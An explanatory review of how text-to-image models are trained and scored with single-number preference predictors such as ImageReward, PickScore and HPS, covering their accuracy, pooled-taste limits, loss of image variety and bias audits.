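# Single preference scores and diversity in evaluating text-to-image models

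## How text-to-image models are trained and scored

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, FLUX or Ideogram, turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It can make any number of different pictures from one prompt, and people usually generate a few and keep the one they like. Since 2023, developers have come to rely on preference predictors, which take a prompt and an image and return a single number estimating how much people would like the image. Developers use this number to rank text-to-image models and to train them. The number may not accurately reflect what people want, and a model trained to raise it may produce images that look alike.

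### From noise to picture

Most current models are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both start from pure random noise and remove it a little at a time. To train a diffusion model, engineers add varying amounts of noise to captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it predicts the added noise well. A flow model instead learns a field of directions that carries samples from a simple distribution, such as Gaussian noise, to the distribution of real images, as described in the survey *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026).

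McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, set out the sampling procedure. Time runs backward from $t=1$, where the image $x$ is all noise, to $t=0$, where it is clean. At each step the network receives the current image, the time and a numerical encoding $c$ of the prompt, and it returns a velocity $v$. The program then moves the image a short distance:

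$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} - t_i)\, v(x_i; t_i, c)$$

Each step moves the image toward the average of all the clean images that could have produced the current noisy one. At the start, a great many clean images are possible and their average is a blur, so the early steps determine only coarse features such as layout. As the noise decreases, fewer clean images remain possible and the later steps add detail. McAllister and colleagues used 40 steps.

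The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, point out that with the ordinary sampler, the same seed and prompt always produce the same image. A new seed changes the starting noise, so the early steps settle on a different layout, and the later steps build on it. Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve PAINE*, compare the experience to playing a slot machine, since a user who is unhappy with an image tries again. They also tested whether some seeds score well regardless of the prompt. With 20 images for each of 50 prompts, they found very little correlation between a starting noise's score on one prompt and its score on another.

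Training changes how the network maps noise to images, but it doesn't change the noise, which comes from outside the network. Zhang and Liu note that an update can map many seeds to the same image. When that happens, new noise no longer gives the user a new image.

### Guidance

Almost every text-to-image model in use also applies guidance, a sampling setting that pushes images harder toward the prompt. Ho and Salimans introduced the standard version in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training they randomly withheld the label, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At sampling time they computed both predictions and combined them as $(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$, where $z$ is the noisy image, $c$ the label or prompt, and $w$ the strength. A larger $w$ moves the image further from what the network would draw without a prompt. The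 images get cleaner and match the prompt better, but they vary less. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) gives a two-dimensional toy example in which guidance eliminates the outliers but crowds the remaining samples into the centre of the distribution. McAllister and colleagues show the same effect with the prompt "A cat wearing ski goggles is exploring in the snow." Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced varied but poor-quality images that often missed the prompt. Adding guidance sharply improved quality and prompt match but reduced variety. A model can therefore lose variety before it is trained on a preference score, so a fair comparison has to hold the guidance setting fixed.

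### Post-training

Developers train these models in two phases. Pre-training uses huge, loosely curated collections of images to teach the network as much as possible about the visual world. Post-training is much shorter, and McAllister and colleagues describe its purpose as concentrating the model's output on desirable regions. According to *Lens* (2026), a technical report on an image model, early post-training mostly meant further training on selected examples, while recent work has turned to reinforcement learning and to learning from pairs of better and worse images. In reinforcement learning, the model generates images, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring images more likely. Flow-GRPO is a widely used method that applies group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to flow models. In the released versions that Zhang and Liu studied,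 it generates 24 images for one prompt, adding a little fresh noise at each step so that the generation paths differ, and scores each image. It then raises the likelihood of images that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Training usually also includes a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from where it started.

### Inception Score and FID

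Before 2023 researchers mostly scored image generators on large sets of images. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Inception Score. It uses Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection, to assign each generated image a probability for every label. A recognisable image should get one label with high probability, and a varied set should get many different labels. The score combines both by measuring how far, on average, the label probabilities for single images differ from those for the whole set. Salimans and colleagues recommended using about 50,000 images because part of the score measures diversity.

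The Inception Score never looks at real pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to repair that. They passed real and generated images through the same network but took the features from a late layer in place of the labels, and summarised each set by the mean and the covariance of those features. With $m$ and $C$ for the generated set and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real one, the squared distance is

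$$d^2 = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

and lower is better. The first term asks whether generated images have the right features on average, and the second whether those features spread out as they do in real images. A generator that drew one flawless face over and over would have a covariance of zero, and its distance from a varied collection of real faces would stay large however good the face. FID also reacts to plain damage: when Heusel and colleagues added blur, noise or black rectangles to photographs of faces, it climbed steadily with the amount.

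Ho and Salimans's guidance experiments show that the Inception Score can improve while FID worsens. On ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, sampled in 256 steps, their model had an FID of 7.27 and an Inception Score of 82 with no guidance. A little guidance ($w=0.3$) improved both, to 2.43 and 158. Strong guidance ($w=4$) raised the Inception Score to 421 but worsened FID to 21.53. The Inception Score can keep rising because it measures variety across categories but not within them. Repeating one perfect image of a malamute a thousand times would not lower the Inception Score as long as the other categories also appeared, but it would worsen FID.

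### The turn to preference predictors in 2023

Neither the Inception Score nor FID takes the prompt into account, and neither was built to predict which of two pictures a person would choose. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, March 2023) tested both against such choices. Its dataset contains 98,807 images that users of a Stable Diffusion chat channel generated from 25,205 prompts, and records the one image per prompt that the user picked for refinement. The Inception Score was 16.27 for the chosen images and 16.23 for the others, well within the margin of error, and FID showed no significant difference either. The paper suggested several reasons: networks like Inception rely more on texture than shape, and so may miss a misplaced limb; they were trained on photographs, while users asked for oil paintings and cyborgs; and they have no information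 about what the user wanted. It also introduced the Human Preference Score (HPS), a predictor trained on these choices and the first of a series.

A month later, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared whole models in *ImageReward*. They ranked six generators by hand on 100 prompts from real users and tested how well each automatic measure reproduced the ranking. The rank correlation was 0.09 for FID, 0.60 for CLIP score (an older measure of how well an image matches its text) and 1.00 for ImageReward, their new predictor. They also objected that FID compares images with a reference set, not with people's preferences, and that it cannot pick out one good image because it needs a whole dataset.

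These results persuaded much of the field, and they do show that FID is a bad guide to which images people like, but they are much weaker evidence about variety. In Wu and colleagues' data, the chosen and rejected images came from the same prompts, so the two sets would be about equally varied whatever the users preferred. Xu and colleagues had each model make ten images per prompt and included only the best one in the ranking, so a model gained nothing by making ten different good images instead of ten similar ones. Their FID figures also came from a different set of prompts, on which ImageReward's correlation with the human ranking dropped to 0.77. None of these correlations is very secure, because they are based on only six models.

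### What preference predictors are for

A preference predictor learns from people's choices between images, then gives each pair of prompt and image a single score. Common examples are ImageReward, PickScore and the later HPS versions. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward in three ways at once, all of which are still standard.

The simplest use of a preference score is to compare models. Researchers generate images with each model from a fixed list of prompts, score every image, and compare the models' averages. Xu and colleagues averaged scores across 1,000 images per model.

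Researchers also use predictors to select and filter images. Xu and colleagues used one to pick the best of 64 images for a prompt. Wu and colleagues used HPS to sort a large collection into good and bad examples, and added the phrase "Weird image." to the captions of the bad ones. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the result and steered new images away from that phrase. Kim and colleagues trained a small network to predict an image's score from its starting noise, so that they could generate images only from promising seeds.

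The remaining use of the score is as a reward for training the generator. Xu and colleagues trained the generator directly by backpropagating the gradient of ImageReward through a late denoising step. They used a late step because every image scored low in the first 15 of 40 steps, which made those scores uninformative. Reinforcement learning has since become the more common method, and preference rewards are now used in training the strongest open models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare images from competing models, and used it in post-training FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.

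Choosing the best of several images can improve results about as much as training the model. Zhang and Liu studied a model trained with Flow-GRPO on an automatic check of whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear in the image. Using the same check to choose among eight images from the model before this training recovered 90 percent of the gain on five of the six skills tested, but only 41 percent on placing objects in the right spatial relation. Selection leaves the model unchanged, so it can still produce the rejected kinds of image for the next user, whereas training changes what it can produce.

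### Collapse, hacking and two kinds of variety

Mode collapse is a term from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators. A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes a common failure in which the discriminator still classifies the generator's outputs as real, but those outputs are always the same. A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as images that share a composition, a type of face or a style. In mode collapse, a model loses most of its modes and produces near-copies from the few that remain. For example, it might respond to a hundred requests for "a dog" with the same golden retriever, seated and facing left.

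Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws, without improving what the score was meant to measure. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on a preference predictor alone, the predicted score kept rising while the actual quality levelled off and then fell. Even after they added rewards for following the prompt, the model sometimes wrote garbled lettering where nobody had asked for text, in one case across a napkin. McAllister and colleagues explain that such errors appear because post-training lacks the constant pull toward real images that pre-training provides, so anything the reward ignores can drift.

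Variety comes in two forms. Seed-to-seed variety is how much the images differ when only the seed changes. Four images for the prompt "a kitchen" might show a farmhouse kitchen, a galley, a restaurant kitchen and one in a student flat, or the same white marble island four times. Requested variety is how much the images differ when the prompts ask for different things, such as faces, styles, layouts or lighting. Ban and colleagues give an example of a model losing requested variety. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX.2 followed it, but the post-trained model drifted toward photorealism. A model can lose one form and keep the other. It might change the composition with every seed but render every image as a glossy photograph, or follow each requested style but draw the same scene each time.

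### One image at a time

Salimans and colleagues traced collapse in GANs to the discriminator, which processes each image separately. Its feedback therefore can't push the generator to make its outputs less alike, so the outputs all move toward whichever point the discriminator currently scores as most realistic. Salimans and colleagues addressed this by having the discriminator process several images together.

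A preference predictor, like the original discriminator, judges each image alone, so its scores don't measure how much a generator's images differ. GRPO does not change this, because it compares images within a group only by these scores. Suppose four different pictures for a prompt score 21, 22, 22 and 23, an average of 22. Four copies of the last would average 23, so a generator that repeats its best picture scores higher than one that produces different pictures. If all four pictures are equally good, four copies of one get the same average as the four different pictures.

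## How preference predictors are built and how well they match people's choices

Developers build a preference predictor from a network that can already relate images to text. They collect images made from the same prompt, ask people which they like better, and adjust the network until its scores reproduce the answers. The method has changed little since 2023, but the networks have grown, and predictors differ considerably in who was asked and what the questions were.

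### Fitting scores to choices

Nearly all of these predictors rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into ratings. It gives each image $x$ a score $s(p,x)$ for its prompt $p$, and it assumes that the chance of someone choosing image A over image B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

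Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means 73 percent, a gap of 2 means 88 percent and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. For each recorded choice, with $x_w$ the chosen image and $x_l$ the rejected one, training tries to lower the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(p,x_w) - s(p,x_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction cuts it to 0.13 and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction raises it to 2.13, so the largest corrections go to the pairs that the network has most wrong.

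Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with this loss. Their annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine images without ties gives 36 pairs. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained PickScore with a close variant that also accepts ties. When a user had no preference, the target probability was 50 percent for each image.

The training loss depends only on differences in score between images for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every image for one prompt wouldn't change the loss, so the scores have no natural zero, and a 22 from one predictor can't be compared with an 11 from another.

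PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The raw score is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It varies very little between images generated from the same prompt, so *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) multiplies it by 100. If two images have similarities of 0.28 and 0.27, the gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of 1, which predicts that 73 percent of people would choose the first image. Training divides the similarity by a learned constant, so the 73 percent holds only if that constant is 0.01.

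On this scale, differences that look meaningful in a table can correspond to nearly even preferences. On photographic prompts in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 27.27 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 averages 27.46. A gap of 0.19 between two images would predict a 55 percent preference for the higher-scoring one. The benchmark's 20 generators span about 3.5 points on those prompts.

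### Who chose, and what they were asked

| Predictor | Starting network | Comparisons | Who chose | What they were asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | 136,892 | Trained annotators from a data company | Rate match to prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | 583,747 | 4,375 users of a free web app | Pick the image you prefer, or call a tie |
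| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP | 798,090 | 57 contractors | Rank by looks and match to prompt, with looks first when one image is badly flawed |
| MPS (2024) | CLIP | 918,315 | 170 crowd workers, three per pair | Rate looks, detail, match to prompt, and overall |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Choose by looks, match to prompt and coherence |
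| HPSv3++ (2026) | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 212,000 new ones | Annotators, with labels filtered by two automatic judges | Choose once for match to prompt and once for looks |

PickScore's data come closest to ordinary use. App users typed a prompt, picked one of two images, and then saw a new image in place of the one they rejected, with no instructions about what to value. The contractors who ranked images for HPSv2 followed written rules. If one image was more attractive and the other was badly distorted or blurred, they ranked the attractive one higher even if it followed the prompt less well. In the guide's example, the prompt is "A cat with two horns on its head", and a good picture of a cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a deformed picture that fits the prompt better. When two images were about equally appealing, contractors ranked them by how well they followed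 the prompt. A high HPSv2 score therefore partly reflects these rules.

Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the user prompts before anyone generated or ranked an image. The name of one fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, appeared in about 15 percent of the prompts in their source, and they reasoned that such words would be unfair to generators not trained on his work. They told ChatGPT to remove modifiers unrelated to the main content, such as resolution, light, image quality and authors. A request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting became "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". The rewriting makes the comparison between generators fairer, but it also means that HPSv2 learned from relatively few cases in which an image failed to match the style or lighting a user had requested. This is a weakness when HPSv2 is used to judge whether images show the variety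 that users asked for.

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) presents MPS, an early attempt to separate the reasons people prefer one image to another. Annotators rated both images in each of 918,315 pairs from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail quality (including problems such as distorted hands and blurred texture) and match to the prompt, as well as overall. The predictor takes the prompt, the image, and a list of words that represents one dimension, such as "light, color, clarity". It masks the parts of the prompt that have little to do with those words before it computes a score.

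*HPSv3* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, a large language model that also accepts images. The network outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. It predicts the chance that a person will choose one image over another by averaging over both spreads. A wide spread pulls the prediction toward 50 percent, which reduces the effect of pairs that annotators may have mislabelled. On the same data, a version built on CLIP correctly predicted 63.5 percent of held-out choices, and the 7-billion-parameter vision-language version predicted 76.9 percent. The new loss, which uses these spreads, accounted for only 0.6 percentage points of the difference.

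### Accuracy on held-out choices

The usual test gives a predictor pairs it has not seen and counts how often the higher score goes to the image that people chose. Ma and colleagues compared the main predictors on the test sets of four datasets:

| Predictor | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untuned | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
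| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

The four older predictors are no longer state of the art, though researchers still use them widely. Their training images came from generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and none of them scores above 66 percent on the HPSv3 test, which includes newer generators and good real photographs. The table also shows that scores depend heavily on whose choices are in the test. PickScore reaches 70.5 percent on choices by users of its own app, while HPSv2 reaches only 63.8 percent there, despite being trained on more comparisons.

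People disagree with one another, so no predictor can match everyone. In Xu and colleagues' study, annotators agreed with each other on 65.3 percent of pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 71.2 percent. In the HPSv2 test, where ten people ranked every group of images, two annotators agreed 78.1 percent of the time, and a single annotator agreed with the group's averaged ranking 85.0 percent of the time. HPSv2's score of 83.3 percent is close to 85.0 percent, so most of its remaining error on that test comes from disagreement among the annotators. A better network could improve little on that score unless its input identified the person whose choice it was predicting.

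Ma and colleagues report average agreement, or "convergence", of 76.5 percent for their own data and 59.9 percent for HPSv2's. Wu and colleagues report 78.1 percent for HPSv2's data, a gap so large that the two groups must be measuring different things. Ma and colleagues' figures are useful for comparing those two datasets, but for little else.

PickScore appears to predict a user's choice about as well as a stranger does. In its best-known result, it predicted 70.5 percent of users' choices, compared with 68.0 percent for human judges. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Random guessing scored 56.8 percent rather than 50 because the method gives half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie. PickScore's lead over the judges amounts to about 13 of the 500 test examples, which could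 easily be luck.

Average accuracy also doesn't show that some pairs are much easier to predict than others. Wu and colleagues broke down their results by generator. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, annotators agreed 92.2 percent of the time and HPSv2 matched people's choices in 96.5 percent of cases. Between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, agreement was 65.2 percent and accuracy 72.0 percent. Choosing among several images from one model, or training that model, involves close pairs, so a predictor's accuracy should be nearer 72 percent.

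### The newest vision-language judges

*HPSv3++* (2026) deals with close pairs directly. Its developers used one recent model, Qwen-Image, to generate a set of six images for each of about 185,000 prompts, and had annotators compare images within each set. Starting from HPSv3, they trained a new predictor that reaches 86.7 percent on the HPSv3 test, 9.8 points above HPSv3 itself, and 76.3 percent on GenAI-Bench, a separate public benchmark. On its own new test, it reaches 88.1 percent for how well images match the prompt and 79.1 percent for how they look.

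The last two figures overstate HPSv3++'s accuracy. After the annotators had finished, two automatic judges, HPSv3 and a general vision-language model, scored every pair, and the developers dropped a human label whenever both judges disagreed with it. This cut about 309,000 labels to 212,000. The developers treat the dropped labels as obvious errors, and some surely were, but others would have been honest choices that current models can't predict. Removing those choices makes the test set easier for HPSv3++, which is descended from HPSv3. If HPSv3++ had been wrong on all the dropped pairs, its accuracy on the original labels would be about 56 percent for looks and 58 percent for match to the prompt. The true values lie between these and the published ones.

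As reinforcement learning proceeded, the images generated for a prompt became less varied, and the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group of them fell from 1.07 to 0.82. The developers interpreted this as HPSv3 becoming less able to tell images apart, so they trained HPSv3++ to spread its scores further apart. Its spread rose from 1.23 to 2.67 over the same training. But if the images really are nearly the same, their scores should be close. A wider spread gives the image model larger score differences to learn from, whether or not people could see a difference between the images.

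Other vision-language judges are trained on a broader mix of data. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), UnifiedReward-2.0 uses both pairwise choices and ratings of single outputs, covers image editing and video as well as text-to-image, and combines all of it into one score. Some researchers skip the special training and ask a general vision-language model which image is better. This is much cheaper than hiring annotators, but the errors are systematic. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of Qwen2.5-VL with those of Pick-a-Pic users. The model tended to choose images that were coherent and consistent with the requested style, while people gave more weight to photographic realism, even when the image missed some of the style. Adding more synthetic labels would not average out these errors, so Pham and colleagues use a small set of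 human labels to correct them.

### What a single score does well

Predictors are much better at ranking generators than at predicting a single choice, because errors on individual images tend to cancel out over thousands of images. Ma and colleagues compared predictors' rankings of 11 generators with human rankings. The rank correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP. In an earlier comparison by Kirstain and colleagues, using nine models and 100 photo captions, PickScore had a correlation of 0.917 with human judgements. FID had a correlation of −0.900, which means it ranked the models in nearly the reverse of the human order.

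Guidance strength explains part of FID's failure there. Kirstain and colleagues note that strong guidance worsens FID, while people usually find the resulting images more pleasing. The app's users did tend to choose images made at a guidance scale of 9 over images made at 3. Strong guidance makes images less varied, which worsens FID, but a person comparing two pictures can see only that one is cleaner. PickScore's high correlation shows that it tracks what people like in single images, which is what the raters were judging.

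The scores are also repeatable and cost far less than a panel of people, who would not give the same answers twice. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight graphics cards, and a trained predictor gives the same image the same score every time. When Wu and colleagues split each style's 800 benchmark prompts into ten groups, a generator's average score usually varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between groups.

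A predictor can also be used to pick the best of several images. Kirstain and colleagues generated many candidates per prompt by changing the seed and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning", then used PickScore to select one. Human raters preferred the selected image to the image model's ordinary output 71.4 percent of the time, and to the image selected with untuned CLIP 71.3 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that a single score is useful for someone with typical taste who wants one good image.

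### Richly detailed images

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that predictors built on CLIP and BLIP have a flaw that matters more as generators improve. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. If $I(v;t)$ is the information that an image $v$ shares with its text $t$, and $I(v|t)$ is everything else in the image, they approximate CLIP's score as

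$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

When a weak generator begins to produce what the prompt describes, the numerator grows and the score rises. Once the image contains everything in the prompt, adding texture, background or atmosphere increases only the denominator, so the score falls. For the prompt "a lighthouse", a plain lighthouse would then score higher than one with a storm behind it.

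To test this, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts, had a language model write a richer version of each, and generated images from both versions with six generators. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all gave the images from the richer prompts lower average scores on every generator. An aesthetic predictor, which scores the image alone, gave them higher scores on every generator.

PickScore's average fell with all three generators, but mostly by a small amount. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 it fell from 20.69 to 20.40, which corresponds to a 57 percent preference for the plainer image. With FLUX.1-dev it fell by 0.12, which corresponds to 53 percent, and with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by 0.02, which is practically even. The drop was largest with the oldest generator, the reverse of what one would expect from the argument.

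The lower scores may not be errors, because nobody asked people which of the two images they preferred. Ba and colleagues assumed that the richer image was better, and built the same assumption into a dataset of 360,000 triplets. Each triplet contains an image that a Pick-a-Pic user rejected, the one the user chose, and a new image from a richer prompt, which is ranked first by definition. PickScore still scored the new image above the user's choice in 75 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for ImageReward and 53 percent for CLIP. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the richer prompt, because the new images all came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a better generator than those used for the other two images.

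Their replacement, the ICT score, stops rewarding a closer match once the image contains everything in the text, so extra detail no longer lowers an image's score. It ranked the new image first in every test triplet. People had judged only the choice between the two original images, and there the ICT score agreed with them 65 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for PickScore. The study makes a good case that CLIP undervalues detail. Predictors trained on human choices also seem to undervalue it, but only slightly, at least on average.

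### Four predictors on the same hundred prompts

If preference predictors all measured the same thing with small random errors, an image that scored clearly higher on one would usually score higher on the others. Kim and Mills (2026) tested this with the generator SDXL in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*. They trained small networks to predict a finished image's HPSv2 score from the prompt and the starting noise. For each of 100 prompts, they generated an image from whichever of 100 starting noises had the highest predicted score, and compared it with an ordinary SDXL image.

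With the best of the three network designs, HPSv2 scored the selected image higher on 58 of 100 prompts, HPSv3 on 61, PickScore on 56 and ImageReward on 43. All four scored it higher on only 16 prompts, compared with 12 and 14 for the other two designs. The remaining figures, all for the best design, can be calculated from the published counts for pairs and triples of predictors. No predictor scored the selected image higher on 13 prompts, and the four were split on the other 71. Any two of HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore agreed on 67 or 68 prompts. ImageReward agreed with each of the others on 54 to 59, not much more than the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

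One example is the prompt "Four dogs on the street". Two of the designs produced four dogs, and those images had the highest HPSv2 and HPSv3 scores. PickScore gave its highest score to an image with three dogs. ImageReward gave one of the correct images its lowest score, below the ordinary image.

Many of these pairs must have been close. On a larger set of prompts, the same selection raised SDXL's average HPSv2 score by only 0.19 points on the hundredfold scale, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 55 percent. Predictors will disagree on pairs that people would also disagree on. The study had no human judges, so it can't show which predictor was right. It does show that a small gain on one predictor is weak evidence that the others would also score the images higher, and even weaker evidence that people would notice an improvement.

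Zhang and colleagues' results suggest one reason predictors disagree. They tested the older predictors against separate human ratings of looks, detail and match to the prompt. PickScore matched 71 percent of people's choices on looks and on match to the prompt, but only 57 percent on detail. Retraining a PickScore-style network on their own data left its accuracy on detail at 57 percent. MPS, which takes the dimension being rated as an input, reached 85 percent on detail. People's overall choices evidently don't depend closely on how well details such as hands and textures are drawn, so a score fitted to those choices carries little information about detail. Two predictors whose annotators weighed looks, detail and match to the prompt differently will then disagree on some pairs where each image is better in a different respect.

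### Pooled taste

Suppose that 100 people compare two pictures of a living room, one in a sleek modern style X and one in a cluttered rustic style Y. Sixty choose X and 40 choose Y. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted chance of choosing X equals the observed share, 0.6, and so the fitted gap is

$$s_X - s_Y = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The predictor matches the split exactly, but a generator that maximises its score will produce X every time, because X scores higher. It would do the same if the split were only 51 to 49.

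Whether a generator should always produce the most popular style depends on how many images each person sees. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer style X, 40 prefer style Y, and the generator knows nothing about them. If each person sees one image, always producing X pleases 60 people. Producing X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent of the time pleases 52 on average, so maximizing the preference score works better. But most users see four images. Always producing X still pleases 60 people, while choosing X or Y with equal probability for each image gives every person a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one in the style they prefer, even though the average score of the images is lower.

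The gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 people had the same taste and each chose X 60 percent of the time, depending on mood. The generator never satisfies 40 of the people in the first case, but satisfies everyone at least some of the time in the second. The two cases look identical in a dataset that pools choices without recording who made them.

Pooling can also hide strong preferences completely. With a third style, Z, three equal groups might rank the styles X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two thirds of people then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three styles the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

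Data cleaning removes some minority preferences before training starts. Zhang and colleagues disqualified recruits whose trial ratings differed too much from the majority's. Ma and colleagues admitted only annotators who gave the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs that professional artists had already judged, and used annotated pairs for training only when confidence in the label exceeded 95 percent. These steps remove careless work, but also people with unusual taste and pictures that divide opinion, which are hard to distinguish from carelessness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in HPSv2's data they often couldn't tell whether a divergent choice was noise or a different standard of beauty. That data came from 57 contractors, 37 of them aged 25 to 35, so the range of tastes, including tastes in faces, was narrow from the start.

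### Predictors for one person

An alternative to pooling people's choices is to predict each person's separately. Pick-a-Pic makes this possible because it records an anonymous identifier for every user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to fit a separate weighting of several scores for each user. The experiments take the 631 users with the longest histories, hold back 50 choices from each, and fit the weightings on the rest. These heavy users are a minority of the thousands in the dataset.

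Two other projects try to use less data per person. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trains a vision-language judge to infer from a few of a user's past choices which criteria that user seems to apply, state them in words, and then compare two new images by those criteria. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), a new user rates 15 images, and the predictor represents that user as a blend of five people from its training data. For users outside its training data, it predicted both individual ratings and the average across users better than HPSv3 did.

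The gain on individual ratings is expected under the pooled-taste argument, since HPSv3 has to give an image the same score for every user. The gain on average ratings is harder to interpret, because the personalised predictor was trained on other users' ratings from the same dataset and HPSv3 was not. Some of the advantage may therefore come from exposure to the images and the rating scale.

Personalisation would give the 40 people who like rustic living rooms the images they want, provided the generator can identify the user. It would not by itself restore variety for any individual user, because a personal predictor still scores one image at a time. Someone who prefers modern rooms 60 percent of the time and rustic ones 40 percent would get a modern room from every seed.

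## Audits of what raises a preference score

An audit is meant to find which features of an image raise a predictor's score, which the predictor's accuracy doesn't show. The auditor changes one feature, such as the lighting or the age of the person in the image, keeps everything else as close to the original as possible, and scores both versions with the same prompt. If the score moves in the same direction across many images, the changed feature is probably the cause.

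A small, consistent bias in a preference predictor can change what a generator learns to produce while barely affecting the predictor's accuracy. For example, a predictor might add 0.2 points to any picture lit by an evening sun. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 0.2 points turn an even choice into a 55 percent preference. The predicted preference would change only on close pairs where one picture has the light and the other doesn't, so accuracy would hardly change. But a generator trained to raise the score could gain 0.2 points per image by adding an evening sun to every one.

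### Race and gender

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. It also tested three scorers that don't learn from choices between images: CLIP and VQAScore, which measure how well an image matches its text, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt.

They used three collections of matched images. CausalFace contains faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, SocialCounterfactuals adds occupations, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and settings. The images in a matched set differ mainly in the person's race or gender, although earrings, facial hair and details of the background sometimes change too. The prompts named an occupation or a trait, as in "A photo of a trustworthy person". For each scorer, collection and prompt, the researchers fitted the regression

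$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

They first rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a $\beta_2$ of 0.5 means that images of women score half a standard deviation above images of men. The last coefficient measures any gap for a group such as Black women that the separate race and gender coefficients don't explain. If the images in a set are equally good and the score measures only quality, all three coefficients should be close to zero.

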